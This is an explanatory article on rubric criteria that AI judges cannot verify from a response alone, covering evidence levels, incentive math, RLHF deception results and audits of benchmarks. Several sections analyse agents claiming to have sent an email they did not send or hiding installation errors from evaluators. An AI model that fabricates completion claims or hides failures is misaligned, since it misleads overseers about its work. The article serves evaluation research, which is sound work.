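# Rubric criteria that an AI judge cannot verify from the response alone

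## What it means that a judge cannot check a criterion

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of another model. Developers use judges when no simple program can grade the work, as with medical advice or a research report. Human graders remain the standard of comparison, but they are expensive, and a judge can read thousands of responses in the time a person needs for a few. Developers use the judge's grades to rank models on benchmarks, to filter training data, and as the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers and adjusts towards those that score well.

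Much of this grading runs on rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria, each a short statement that is either true of the response or not, and each criterion carries a weight, a number that reflects its importance. The judge returns a verdict on every criterion, met or not met, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score. The usual formula appears in the work of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*:

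$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if it does not. The score is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight. Some rubrics include penalties, which are criteria with negative weights for things a response should avoid. For these, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric-based training, divides by the sum of the positive weights only and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. In both versions, a verdict counts the same whether the judge based it on careful reading or a guess.

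Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as a file system or a mail program) for a short memo on a market. The agent must attach a script that reproduces the memo's figures and send the memo to the finance department. Its final response consists of the memo, the script and a closing note in which the agent states that the script works and that finance has the memo. The rubric has five criteria with a total weight of 10.

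| Criterion | Weight | Can the response alone settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The growth figure is correct | 3 | No |
| The attached script runs | 2 | No |
| The agent emailed the memo to finance | 2 | No |
| The memo names two risks | 2 | Yes |
| The memo is under 500 words | 1 | Yes |

A text-only judge receives the task, the criterion and the response, but no reference, log or tool. It can look for two risks in the memo and count the words, and those two criteria are worth 3 of the 10 points. If the memo meets both, its true score is between 0.3 and 1.0, and the judge cannot narrow that range by rereading the memo.

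Judges' instructions seldom let them answer that a criterion cannot be checked. In the judge prompt of *RubricArmor* (2026), a system for generating rubrics, the judge must return exactly PASS or FAIL, and must go by the actual answer "rather than claims of compliance". In the email example, the answer contains only a claim of compliance. The default prompt in *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, adds a third option to "MET" and "UNMET", but only for cases where the judge cannot determine the answer, for example because an attachment is missing.

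A judge can get a hard criterion wrong even when it has the evidence, but it cannot check a criterion at all if the evidence is missing. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) tested judges on 2,458 criteria with human labels, after excluding criteria that depended on missing external information or that nobody could label from the available evidence. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% (the average of its accuracy on met and on unmet criteria, where chance is 50%). The best judge of coding agents' logs, GPT-5.4, reached 89.4%. The remaining errors are mostly errors of reading, which a better reader will make less often, but reading a memo more carefully does not show whether an email was actually sent.

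### Three kinds of missing fact

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) describes the ordinary judge as a function, $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the item being judged, $C$ is the supplied context (the rubric, and perhaps a reference or part of a log), and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The judge has only $x$, $C$ and what it learned in training. It cannot check a criterion when the same $x$ and $C$ could occur whether or not the criterion is met. The survey traces the problem to the state of external systems, which the text does not record, and to facts the judge does not know. For rubrics, it helps to divide external state into how an artifact behaves and what the agent did, because checking each requires different evidence.

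The growth figure is a fact about the world. So is whether a dosage in a medical answer agrees with current prescribing information (an example from You and colleagues), or whether a cited study supports the sentence that cites it. A judge may know some of these facts from training. It may well remember a famous statistic from several years ago, but it is much less likely to know last quarter's growth in a regional market. Whether a judge can check the same criterion may therefore vary with the judge and with the year of the figure.

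The criterion for the script concerns how the code behaves when a computer runs it with particular software versions and a data file in a particular folder. A capable judge can often predict the result correctly from the code, but even if the response includes every line, the judge cannot see whether the data file is missing.

The email is one of the facts about what the agent did. These facts include the effects of an action, such as a message in a mailbox, and the procedure that led to them. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) studied the procedural side with a simulated customer-support desk. In one of the study's faults, the agent refunds the correct amount but skips the required eligibility check. The customer receives the same reply whether or not the agent does the check.

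Mohammadi took correct runs, inserted one fault into each copy, and showed a 14-billion-parameter model only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six types of fault left the reply exactly the same. In all 151 pairs of runs with these faults and their clean originals, the judge gave both runs the same verdict, stated confidence and explanation. It flagged many of the faulty runs, but it flagged their clean originals just as often, so the flags contained no information about the fault. When the same model saw every step of the run and was told to check each one, it caught all the faults of those four types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. The new instruction accounts for part of that improvement, but when the model saw every step and had to assess only the reply, its flag rate was still 69 percentage points higher on the faulty runs than on the clean ones.

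*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges with tools, divides checking in a similar way. Its judges search for information, inspect an environment to verify its state, and go through the critical steps of a process to verify it. These tasks match the three kinds of missing fact only roughly, because a judge can inspect an environment to answer questions about a script as well as about an email.

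### Five levels of evidence

Whether a judge can check a criterion therefore depends on the evidence it has. The memo shows what changes as the judge gets more evidence.

With the response alone, the judge can settle the 3 points for risks and length.

A reference is a correct answer or a source text, here perhaps the statistical release from which the growth figure should come. It lets the judge decide the 3 points for the figure, but doesn't help with the script or the email. It also has to be specific enough to settle whether the response meets the criterion. Peng and colleagues give the example of a criterion that requires the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a source, a date or a snapshot of the web. Two careful graders can consult different good sources on different days and disagree.

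The transcript is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. If it is complete and contains no call to anything that could send mail, the agent did not send the memo, and the closing note is false. If it contains a call with the right address and a confirmation from the mail server, the agent very probably sent it. The transcript may also show that the agent ran the script without error, although a later edit could have broken the script.

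Anthropic's 2026 engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

A transcript mixes evidence of different quality, and a judge has to keep the kinds separate. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The system distinguishes attested evidence, such as a file read or a screenshot taken after an action, from asserted evidence, such as the agent's own report of completion. The judge can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but can never mark a requirement as met on that evidence alone. The memo's closing note is asserted evidence, whether it appears in the response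 or at the end of a transcript.

At the fourth level, the judge has the artifact and can run it. For the memo, this means the judge can run the script to decide whether it earns its 2 points. A judge that can open the script but not run it still has to predict what it will do. Some benchmarks already let the checker run the artifact. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, agents repair faults in real software, and the checking program runs tests on the repaired code.

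The live system is the mail server, the database or the machine the agent worked on. Anthropic gives the example of checking an online purchase in the shop's own records, because a confirmation page can appear even when no order was recorded. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to silence notifications on a computer and claimed to have clicked the "Do Not Disturb" switch. The recorded screenshots were inconclusive, so the judge opened the menu on the machine and found the switch still off. For the memo, checking finance's mailbox would show whether the message arrived and whether the memo was attached.

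More evidence of one kind does not always make up for a lack of another. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes checking programs for agent tasks, lists what such a program receives on different benchmarks. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the program receives the messages and the database before and after the run. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, it receives only the final files. When the messages and the database both bear on a requirement, *Veritas* relies on the database, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. But a refund task may also require the agent to ask for confirmation first, and the program needs the messages to check this if the database records only the refund. When nothing the program receives can show whether a requirement was met, the program's author must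 declare it unchecked and may not invent a substitute test.

### Ungrounded and subjective criteria

A judge sometimes lacks the evidence to check a criterion because of how the criterion is worded. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RIFT, a taxonomy of nine ways a rubric can fail, developed from expert critiques of 85 rubrics. One of the nine is the ungrounded criterion, which requires a check that someone could plausibly ground or bound but omits what the grader needs for it. The missing information may be the answer key, accepted variants, tolerances or decision rules, or it may be limits on what and how much to check and guidance on how to judge conflicting evidence.

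RIFT treats a criterion as uncheckable in any of three cases. In the first, the task has a definite answer but the rubric doesn't supply it. The example is a request to compute the totals of 30 invoices, with ten points for "Totals are correct". In the second, the criterion requires an open-ended check of facts about the world. For instance, a rubric may require that all facts be true or that restaurants be open right now, without saying which facts to check, which sources count or how many errors are too many. In the third, the criterion depends on a measurement whose standard is unspecified, such as "Exactly 20 pages" with no font or page size given.

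The growth figure in the memo falls under the first case if the company supplied the data, and under the second if the agent found the figure on the web. Even the word limit falls partly under the third. A 300-word memo passes however the words are counted, but a memo of 495 words plus a table may pass or fail depending on whether the table counts.

A criterion can be ungrounded, uncheckable, or both. "The agent emailed the memo to finance" is precise enough for a judge with access to the mail server to settle without further guidance, but a text-only judge cannot settle it. "Totals are correct" is ungrounded, but a judge that has the 30 invoices can check it by adding them up. Each judge then grades against its own totals, which may differ from another judge's. Aich and colleagues therefore class ungroundedness as a problem of reliability, meaning that different graders, or the same grader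 on another day, may reach different verdicts.

Ungrounded criteria differ from subjective ones. A judge cannot check "Totals are correct" from the response alone, but could do so with a list of the correct totals. For a subjective criterion, such as a requirement that a summary be clear, the judge has the whole summary but no agreed meaning of "clear", so extra evidence would not help. The rubric could supply that meaning by adding a rule, for instance that a clear summary defines its main term and gives one example.

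The distinction is hard to apply. Aich and colleagues took 60 sound rubrics written by experts and had a model damage half the criteria in each. To make criteria ungrounded, the model removed expected values, tolerances, time limits and named sources, but still required the answer to be correct. In the memo, this would turn "States that the market grew 8.2% in 2025, according to the supplied survey" into "The growth figure is correct". A statistical classifier compared each damaged rubric with its original. It identified most kinds of damage well but often confused ungrounded criteria with subjective ones. Claude Opus 4.8 saw only the task and the damaged rubric and had to name the fault. It recognised none of the 60 ungrounded rubrics.

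A rubric's author can repair some criteria by writing the missing fact into them. Gunjal and colleagues ask that every rubric item be self-contained, so that a grader can assess it without external context. The version that states the 8.2% figure meets this requirement, because the rubric's author looked the figure up before any response existed. This repair doesn't work for the email criterion. The agent has not started work when the author writes the rubric, so no one can yet look up whether it will send the message.

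## Theory: what a hidden fact does to the verdict and to incentives

An agent can end its response with "I have sent the memo to finance" whether or not it has emailed the memo. A text-only judge reads the same words in both cases, so it cannot pass the true version more often than the false one.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of such responses. It is then right about 90% of the agents that sent the email and about 10% of the agents that did not, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A stricter judge that passes only 30% is right about 30% and 70%, which also averages 50%. For any pass rate $q$,

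$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Longer reasoning or a vote among several judges can change $q$ but not the result. Mohammadi's pairs of runs with identical replies are a real example of this.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects a comparison between two AI models. Youden's $J$ is the judge's pass rate on responses that meet a criterion minus its pass rate on responses that do not. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and balanced accuracy equals $(J+1)/2$. The gap that the judge reports between two models is the true gap multiplied by $J$. If one model sends the email in 90% of runs and another in 50%, the true gap is 40 percentage points. A judge with a $J$ of 0.5 reports a gap of 20 points, and a judge that cannot tell whether the email was sent reports no gap.

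Plain accuracy can hide the problem. A judge that assumes compliance passes every claim, so its accuracy equals the share of claims that are true. If 95% are true, the judge is 95% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is still 50%. The email criterion is worth 0.2 of the memo's score, so assumed compliance overstates the average score by 0.01 when 5% of claims are false and by 0.08 when 40% are. A developer who tests the judge on mostly honest agents will therefore see a small error and get no warning that it grows when the judge grades a less honest agent.

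### When wording carries information

True and false claims do not always come in the same words. Suppose that agents that sent the email mention the time of sending in 60% of their notes, and agents that did not send it invent a time in 20%. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a note with a time is true:

$$P(\text{sent} \mid \text{time}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Here $p$ is the share of claims that are true, $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.2. If 80 of 100 agents sent the email, 48 of them mention a time, and so do 4 of the other 20. A note that mentions a time is then true in 48 of 52 cases.

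| Share of claims that are true | Probability that a note with a time is true | Probability that a note without a time is true |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 90% |
| 80% | 92% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% |

A judge that must answer "met" or "not met" and picks the more likely verdict passes every note in the first two rows. In those rows, a missing time lowers the probability that the criterion is met, but not below half, so the judge's balanced accuracy is 50% even though the missing time is useful evidence. In the last row, the judge passes the notes with a time and fails the rest, which raises its balanced accuracy to 70%.

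Real judges can also check a response against the task, the rest of the response, and their own knowledge. The closing note may mention an email when the task gave the agent no mail program, the growth figure may contradict the memo's own table, or the judge may remember the correct figure from training. In each case the judge has evidence that helps distinguish responses that meet the criterion from those that don't, so the 50% result no longer applies. A judge who knows only that agents usually send the emails they mention can choose the constant verdict that will be right more often, but still can't tell which agents are lying.

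Evidence from wording also lasts only while the agents' habits stay the same. If training teaches an agent to mention a time whether or not it sent anything, $b$ rises to equal $a$ and the judge can no longer learn anything from the time. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) contains a general version of this argument. It proves that a supervisor with limited resources who sees only text cannot distinguish honest systems from systems that fabricate plausibly, regardless of model size or training method.

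### What happens to rankings

If the judge gives every response the same verdict on an uncheckable criterion, every score moves by the same amount. For example, one memo might meet both checkable criteria while another names two risks but is too long. If the judge passes both memos on all three uncheckable criteria, they score 1.0 and 0.9. If it fails both on all three, they score 0.3 and 0.2. The shorter memo leads by 0.1 either way, so the ranking depends only on the criteria that the judge can check.

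That ranking can still be wrong. If the longer memo's figure is correct, its script works and its email was delivered, and none of this is true of the shorter memo, their true scores are 0.9 and 0.3. The shift also matters when a developer keeps only responses above a fixed score. With a threshold of 0.8, both memos would pass under a lenient judge and neither would pass under a strict one.

A judge that responds to confidence or detail does more damage, because its error varies with how an agent writes. Suppose it passes 95% of closing notes that contain details and 60% of those that do not. A detailed agent sends the email in 60% of runs and gives details in 90% of its notes. A terse agent sends the email in 90% of runs and gives details in 20% of its notes. Neither agent's use of detail depends on whether it sent the email. The judge passes 91.5% of the detailed agent's notes and 67% of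 the terse agent's, so it rates the detailed agent almost 25 points higher even though that agent's rate of sending the email is 30 points lower.

This judge has a $J$ of 0 for each agent taken separately, so Collot and colleagues' formula would predict no gap. The formula holds only if the judge's pass rates on true and false claims are the same for both agents, and here they are not. A developer who validates a judge on one agent's responses could easily miss this, which is why Collot and colleagues recommend a test set with responses from several models.

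### The reward for doing the work

Once the verdict serves as a reward in training, it can also change what the agent does. Let $w$ be the credit for the criterion, 0.2 for the email. The judge passes the agent's claim with probability $a$ if the agent did the work and $b$ if it did not. Doing the work has a cost $c$, measured in reward: it may use up steps that the agent needs for other criteria, or create a chance of a visible error. The agent earns more by doing the work and claiming it than by only claiming it if

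$$w\,(a-b) > c$$

If the judge passes 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, the extra credit is 0.06, and the agent gains from sending the email as long as the effort is equivalent to less than 0.06 in credit. With a blind judge, $a$ equals $b$ and the extra credit is zero, so if sending the email takes any effort, the agent does better by only claiming to have sent it. This holds whether the judge is lenient or strict, since passing 90% of all claims and passing 10% of them both leave $a-b$ at zero. An email takes an agent very little effort, but a long analysis takes much more, so the agent gains more by skipping it.

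This inequality counts only the judge's reward. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) allow for an agent that has also absorbed some of the developer's real aims. They adapt a 1991 economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers with several duties shift effort to the ones their employer can measure. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, and the agent gives an unmeasured quality only $1-\lambda$ of its true weight. If sending the email is worth 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.75, the agent acts as if sending it were worth 0.05, and still sends it when the cost is lower than that. Wang and Huang prove that such an agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the developer would want, and usually puts in less. The shortfall depends on $\lambda$, which a developer has to estimate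 by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

### A formal model of an evaluator who sees only part

So far the agent could only make a claim, but often it can also decide what evidence the evaluator sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this case for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of runs, an algorithm infers a reward from their choices, and the agent trains to maximise that reward. The evaluator in the paper is a person, but the mathematics also applies to an AI judge that chooses between runs in the same way.

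A run has a full history $s$ and a true return $G(s)$, the total reward the evaluator would assign if they knew everything. The agent sees the full history. The evaluator sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B$, a probability for each history that might lie behind it. The evaluator then tends to prefer the run with the higher expected return under that belief, with some random error. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. With enough comparisons it therefore learns how good each run looks:

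$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

It learns this only up to an added constant, which does no harm, because a constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) The damage comes from the difference between $G_{\text{obs}}$ and $G$. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to the truly best policy:

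- Deceptive inflation: the agent's policy has a higher average overestimation error, and looks better.
- Overjustification: the agent's policy has a lower average underestimation error, but its true return is lower. The agent pays to make a good impression.

They prove that when RLHF selects a policy that is not truly best, and would not select the truly best policy, at least one of these failures must occur. The proof assumes that each history always produces the same observation. The selected policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the gap between its apparent and real value must be larger than the best policy's gap. Each gap equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so the selected policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

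The main example is an agent that has installed graphics drivers on a computer and may then install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The agent can discard error messages by adding a short instruction to the command. The evaluator sees only the log. In the table, the evaluator dislikes a hidden failure 1 point more than an open one, and $h$ is the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

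| What happened | Log entry about CUDA | True return | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | Success message | 11 | 11 |
| Agent did not try | None | 1 | $1-6h$ |
| Installation failed openly | Error message | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | None | −5 | $1-6h$ |

The agent gains from hiding a failure whenever $1-6h$ is greater than −4, because the hidden failure then looks better to the evaluator than an open one. This holds when $h$, the evaluator's probability that an empty log conceals a failure, is below 5/6, or about 83%. For a general extra penalty $r$ on hidden failures, the threshold is $5/(5+r)$. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and $h$ is 0.5. An attempt with errors shown has an average return of 3.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly. Hiding errors lowers the average return to 3.0 but raises the evaluator's estimate to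 4.5, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors.

More suspicion does not always fix this. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and $h$ is 0.9. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, but the evaluator sees an empty log and estimates the return at −4.4. An open attempt returns −2.5, and the evaluator estimates it correctly. RLHF therefore selects the open attempt. In this case of overjustification, the agent gives up 3.5 points of real return to show that it is not hiding anything. Similarly, a judge that treats short closing notes as suspect could push agents towards needless displays of effort.

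Lang and colleagues do not model agents that report the outcomes of their own actions to the evaluator. The memo's closing note is such a report, and it gives the agent more opportunity to mislead than an empty log does. They also consider an ideal evaluator who knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. For that evaluator, the average return that RLHF infers equals the true average, even if no single run is visible. A judge used in training is rarely in this position, because the agent may start to hide errors more often while the judge's estimate of how often it does so stays the same.

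### When feedback can reveal the true reward

Suppose the learning algorithm knows what the evaluator saw and believed. It can then look for a reward that explains the evaluator's choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that this recovers the true return, up to a constant, only if no other possible return would have produced the same choices. In their notation the condition is

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma} = \{0\}$$

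The set $\operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$ contains every return that some reward on individual states could generate. The set $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains every change to the return that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for each possible observation. A change in both sets does not affect the feedback. The condition requires that zero be the only element the sets share.

The CUDA example fails the condition. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have discarded errors. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, an algorithm could add 100 points to success with errors discarded, subtract 100 from ordinary success, and still predict every one of the evaluator's choices correctly. An agent trained on that reward would discard errors. In a similar example about installing NumPy, successful installations leave no message unless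 the agent asks for a long log, which the evaluator dislikes. The values of the visible runs then determine the values of the ambiguous ones, so the algorithm can recover the true return.

In four simulated settings where standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy, an algorithm that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. When the theory predicts no remaining ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. Knowing the beliefs at all is harder, because nobody assigns a probability to every possible history of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces histories with a smaller set of features that the evaluator cares about, and shows that an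 approximate description of the beliefs can be enough if it is able to represent the true beliefs. The work is theoretical and offers only a preliminary proposal for building such descriptions in practice.

### Random checks

A developer can also restore the incentive by looking at some of the hidden facts. Suppose a blind judge passes every claim, but with probability $q$ someone checks finance's mailbox. An agent whose claim turns out to be false loses the credit $w$ and a further penalty $L$. Doing the work earns $w-c$. A false claim earns $(1-q)w - qL$ on average. Doing the work pays better when

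$$q > \frac{c}{w+L}$$

If the email is worth 0.2, sending it costs 0.05 and there is no extra penalty, the developer has to check more than 25% of claims. If the agent cannot send the email, perhaps because the mail server is down, it has to choose between a false claim and an admission that earns nothing. Admission is the better choice for the agent only if $q$ exceeds $w/(w+L)$, which is a much higher rate. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) derives essentially this condition for AI agents that exchange claims, with an added term for the cost of writing each report.

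| Extra penalty for a false claim | Checking rate above which the agent does the work | Checking rate above which it admits failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | No rate is enough |
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 20% |

Bańka and Chudziak also ran an experiment in which one GPT-4.1 agent proposed trades and another approved or rejected them. The second agent approved few bad trades at any checking rate tested, so the experiment gives little evidence of where the threshold lies.

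The argument for occasional checks goes back to the economic theory of costly state verification. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a firm that knows its project's earnings and an investor who can learn them only through a costly audit. Without an audit, the firm would always report the earnings that required the smallest payment, so the payment has to be a fixed sum. As with the blind judge, the result cannot depend on a fact that only one side knows. Townsend showed that if audits are not random, the best contract requires one only when earnings are low and the firm pays less than the fixed sum. In the memo example, the agent benefits from claiming success, so a developer would check claims of success but not admissions of failure.

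Townsend then showed that random audits can do even better, because the threat of an audit keeps the firm honest at a lower cost. If penalties have no upper limit, the audit rate can fall almost to zero. A rubric's penalties are limited when scores cannot fall below zero. An agent that makes a false claim about the email can then lose at most the other 0.8 of its score, so the checking rate cannot go below the one in the last row of the table.

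In Townsend's model, audits are always accurate and both sides agree on the rules in advance. The advance agreement matters because a checker who expects honest reports would otherwise have no reason to pay for a check once the reports are in, as *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) points out. A developer can solve this by having a program select the runs to check at random. Mistaken checks are harder to deal with. If finance's mail system is slow, an honest agent may sometimes lose points. If the judge also gives credit for vague statements such as "The memo is ready for finance", the agent can protect itself by writing one.

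Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied a similar way of avoiding checks. They asked language models to rate how much each part of a question had influenced their answer, then tested some of the ratings by changing that part and seeing whether the answer changed. The tests were noisy, so even truthful ratings lost points. When the tests concentrated on the parts rated most important, a simulated agent that maximised its expected score rated 36.9% of the parts at zero to avoid them. When 10% of the tests were chosen without regard to the ratings, about 98% of its ratings were truthful. For the memo, this suggests checking some responses whatever their wording.

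Real language models followed these incentives less closely than the simulated agent. Five commercial models almost always chose the report with the highest expected payoff when the prompt listed the payoffs. When the prompt only described the checking rule, they chose the truthful report much less often, even under a rule that rewarded it. An agent in training does not have to work out the rule, because training reinforces whatever has scored well. But at a checking rate of 5%, it is penalized for only about one false claim in twenty.

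## Audits of existing rubrics: how common such criteria are

The distortion that blind verdicts cause in a benchmark depends on how many of its criteria the judge cannot check. Several groups have counted such criteria, or similar ones, in existing rubrics. Their figures range from about 3% to more than 40%, largely because the groups differed in what they counted and how.

### How experts built RIFT

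In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) built the first version of the taxonomy from 85 rubrics in five collections. Experts wrote two of the collections, one for complex instructions and one (ResearchRubrics) for long research reports, and the other three were generated automatically. Three experts annotated each rubric, for a total of 255 annotations.

The experts began without categories and wrote free-form critiques of a first batch of rubrics. GPT-5.2 grouped the critiques into candidate failure modes, which the experts revised by hand. In three further rounds, they labelled a new batch, noted faults that fitted no category, and revised the list again. They stopped when new rubrics showed no new kinds of fault. The first version had eight failure modes, and the later version by Aich and colleagues has nine.

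Ungrounded criteria, which require a factual check but supply nothing to check against, were common in both kinds of rubric. The experts found at least one in 42.1% of the human-written rubrics and 46.7% of the generated ones. The gap was much larger for subjective wording, which appeared in 52.6% of the human-written rubrics and 86.7% of the generated ones. Human-written rubrics may contain ungrounded criteria because an expert who writes "the dose is correct" knows the dose and doesn't notice that the grader may not.

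The experts' figures are shares of rubrics, so a rubric counts if it has even one ungrounded criterion. If a rubric has ten criteria and each has an independent 6% chance of being ungrounded, there is a 46% chance that at least one is. The figures are therefore compatible with a fairly small share of criteria being ungrounded.

People who know the definition can recognise the fault reasonably well. In a final round, pairs of annotators agreed on it 86.7% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when two annotators agree no more often than chance would produce.)

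GPT-5.2 did much worse on 50 further rubrics with expert labels, even with the definitions and examples in its prompt. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.86 for subjective wording and 0.44 for ungrounded criteria. If about 45% of these rubrics had ungrounded criteria, as in the earlier sample, flagging every rubric would score 0.62.

The researchers had a model grade four responses to the same task and measured how much the scores varied. This indirect signal reached 0.72, but that figure is probably optimistic because they chose the cut-off on the same 50 rubrics.

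### Why the wording gives so little away

Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged sound rubrics in an experiment that shows how hard unverifiable criteria are to detect. The 60 rubrics came from Terminal-Bench and GDPval, a set of tasks from professional jobs. A model removed references and checking procedures from some copies and damaged others in different ways.

Experts simulated by a model then rated the criteria. For a task on emergency heart care, for example, the panel of five included a cardiologist and a documentation auditor. Replacing a real requirement with a surface test, such as the presence of a keyword, lowered the panel's average rating of how essential the criteria were by 2.83 standard deviations. Stripping out references and procedures moved none of the 17 measured signals by more than 0.32.

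On 15 of the tasks, the researchers raised the share of stripped criteria from about a quarter to about three quarters. The main signal stayed flat, so the fault was no easier to detect.

Aich and colleagues' statistical classifier still recognised 78% of the ungrounded rubrics. Their criteria seemed slightly less relevant to the task but no less essential, and the classifier relied on that combination. Subjective wording has a similarly slight effect, which helps explain why the classifier mainly confused ungrounded rubrics with subjectively worded ones. But the classifier could compare each rubric with its undamaged original, while an auditor usually has only the finished rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 also had only the finished rubrics, and it recognised none of the 60 ungrounded ones.

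Ungrounded criteria are harder to spot than subjective ones because they lack information the grader needs, rather than containing a word a reader can point to, such as "clear" or "engaging". "Totals are correct" is short, precise and relevant, and it would be a good criterion if an answer key came with it. To notice the gap, a reader has to ask what information the grader will have, and the wording doesn't prompt that question. A capable model may be particularly likely to miss the gap when it can work out or remember the answer itself.

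### An audit of physicians' criteria

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) applied the eight-mode version of RIFT to HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 medical conversations with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. They used language models as detectors and asked about each criterion separately. GPT-5.4 flagged 23.3% of the criteria as ungrounded, and a majority of five detectors flagged 20.6%.

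The two figures are close, but both may be inaccurate. The detectors used the RIFT prompt that had worked poorly for this fault with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 may have done better because it is newer and was given one criterion at a time, but no person labelled the criteria, so there is no way to tell.

The detectors also disagreed about which criteria were faulty, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the failure mode. The same models agreed far more closely when grading whether responses met a criterion, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88. When a criterion is ungrounded, this agreement is weak evidence that the grades are correct, because models can share a mistaken memory or a tendency to accept confident claims.

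Results on MentalHealthBench, a second benchmark in the same audit, show how much the choice of detector matters. On a sample of 880 criteria, one model flagged 12.3% as ungrounded and another flagged 13.3%, but they mostly flagged different criteria. Both models flagged only 3.5%, and at least one flagged about 22% (kappa = 0.17). An auditor could therefore report any of these four figures, depending on whether they used one model or combined both.

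Counting ungrounded criteria does not show how much they affect scores. Dixit and Hosseini measured an effect on scores only for criteria that bundle several requirements. They split each bundle into separate items and had the same judge regrade the same responses. This changed scores by up to 15.9 percentage points on the affected conversations but left the ranking of six models unchanged. Qi and colleagues found that judges disagreed with human preferences more often when a rubric had more faults, but the correlation was weak (0.16) and they counted all failure modes together.

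Nor does 20.6% measure how often a judge has to guess, because a criterion can be ungrounded without being uncheckable, and the reverse.

### RuVerBench: accuracy after the filter

Peng and colleagues' benchmark, RuVerBench, draws on three collections of rubrics for research reports and one for coding agents. They needed criteria that people could label reliably, so they audited 300 source criteria before testing any judge. Most were directly verifiable. The main problem was criteria without a fixed reference, such as those asking for the "most up-to-date" information. They removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable.

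Two groups of annotators then labelled all the remaining criteria independently, which took about 500 hours. They agreed on 90.4%, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The instructions told annotators to count a criterion as met only if there was positive evidence for it, so a plan to do something did not count as having done it. If the evidence did not allow a decision, annotators had to flag the item instead of guessing. The judges that the researchers later tested had to answer yes or no.

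The best judges were about as accurate as the human annotators. In deep research, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, while the two annotator groups averaged 94.5%. In agentic coding, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and the annotators averaged 90.5%. Plain accuracy would have overstated how well a lenient judge performed, because 698 of the 843 coding criteria were met.

| Type of criterion | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
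|---|---|---|---|
| Research: format | 95.6% | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| Research: numbers | 93.8% | 93.3% | 91.9% |
| Research: logic | 95.7% | 86.4% | 91.2% |
| Research: facts | 93.8% | 91.0% | 90.3% |
| Coding: requested task | 84.7% | 86.4% | 86.5% |
| Coding: planning | 83.7% | 92.6% | 82.7% |
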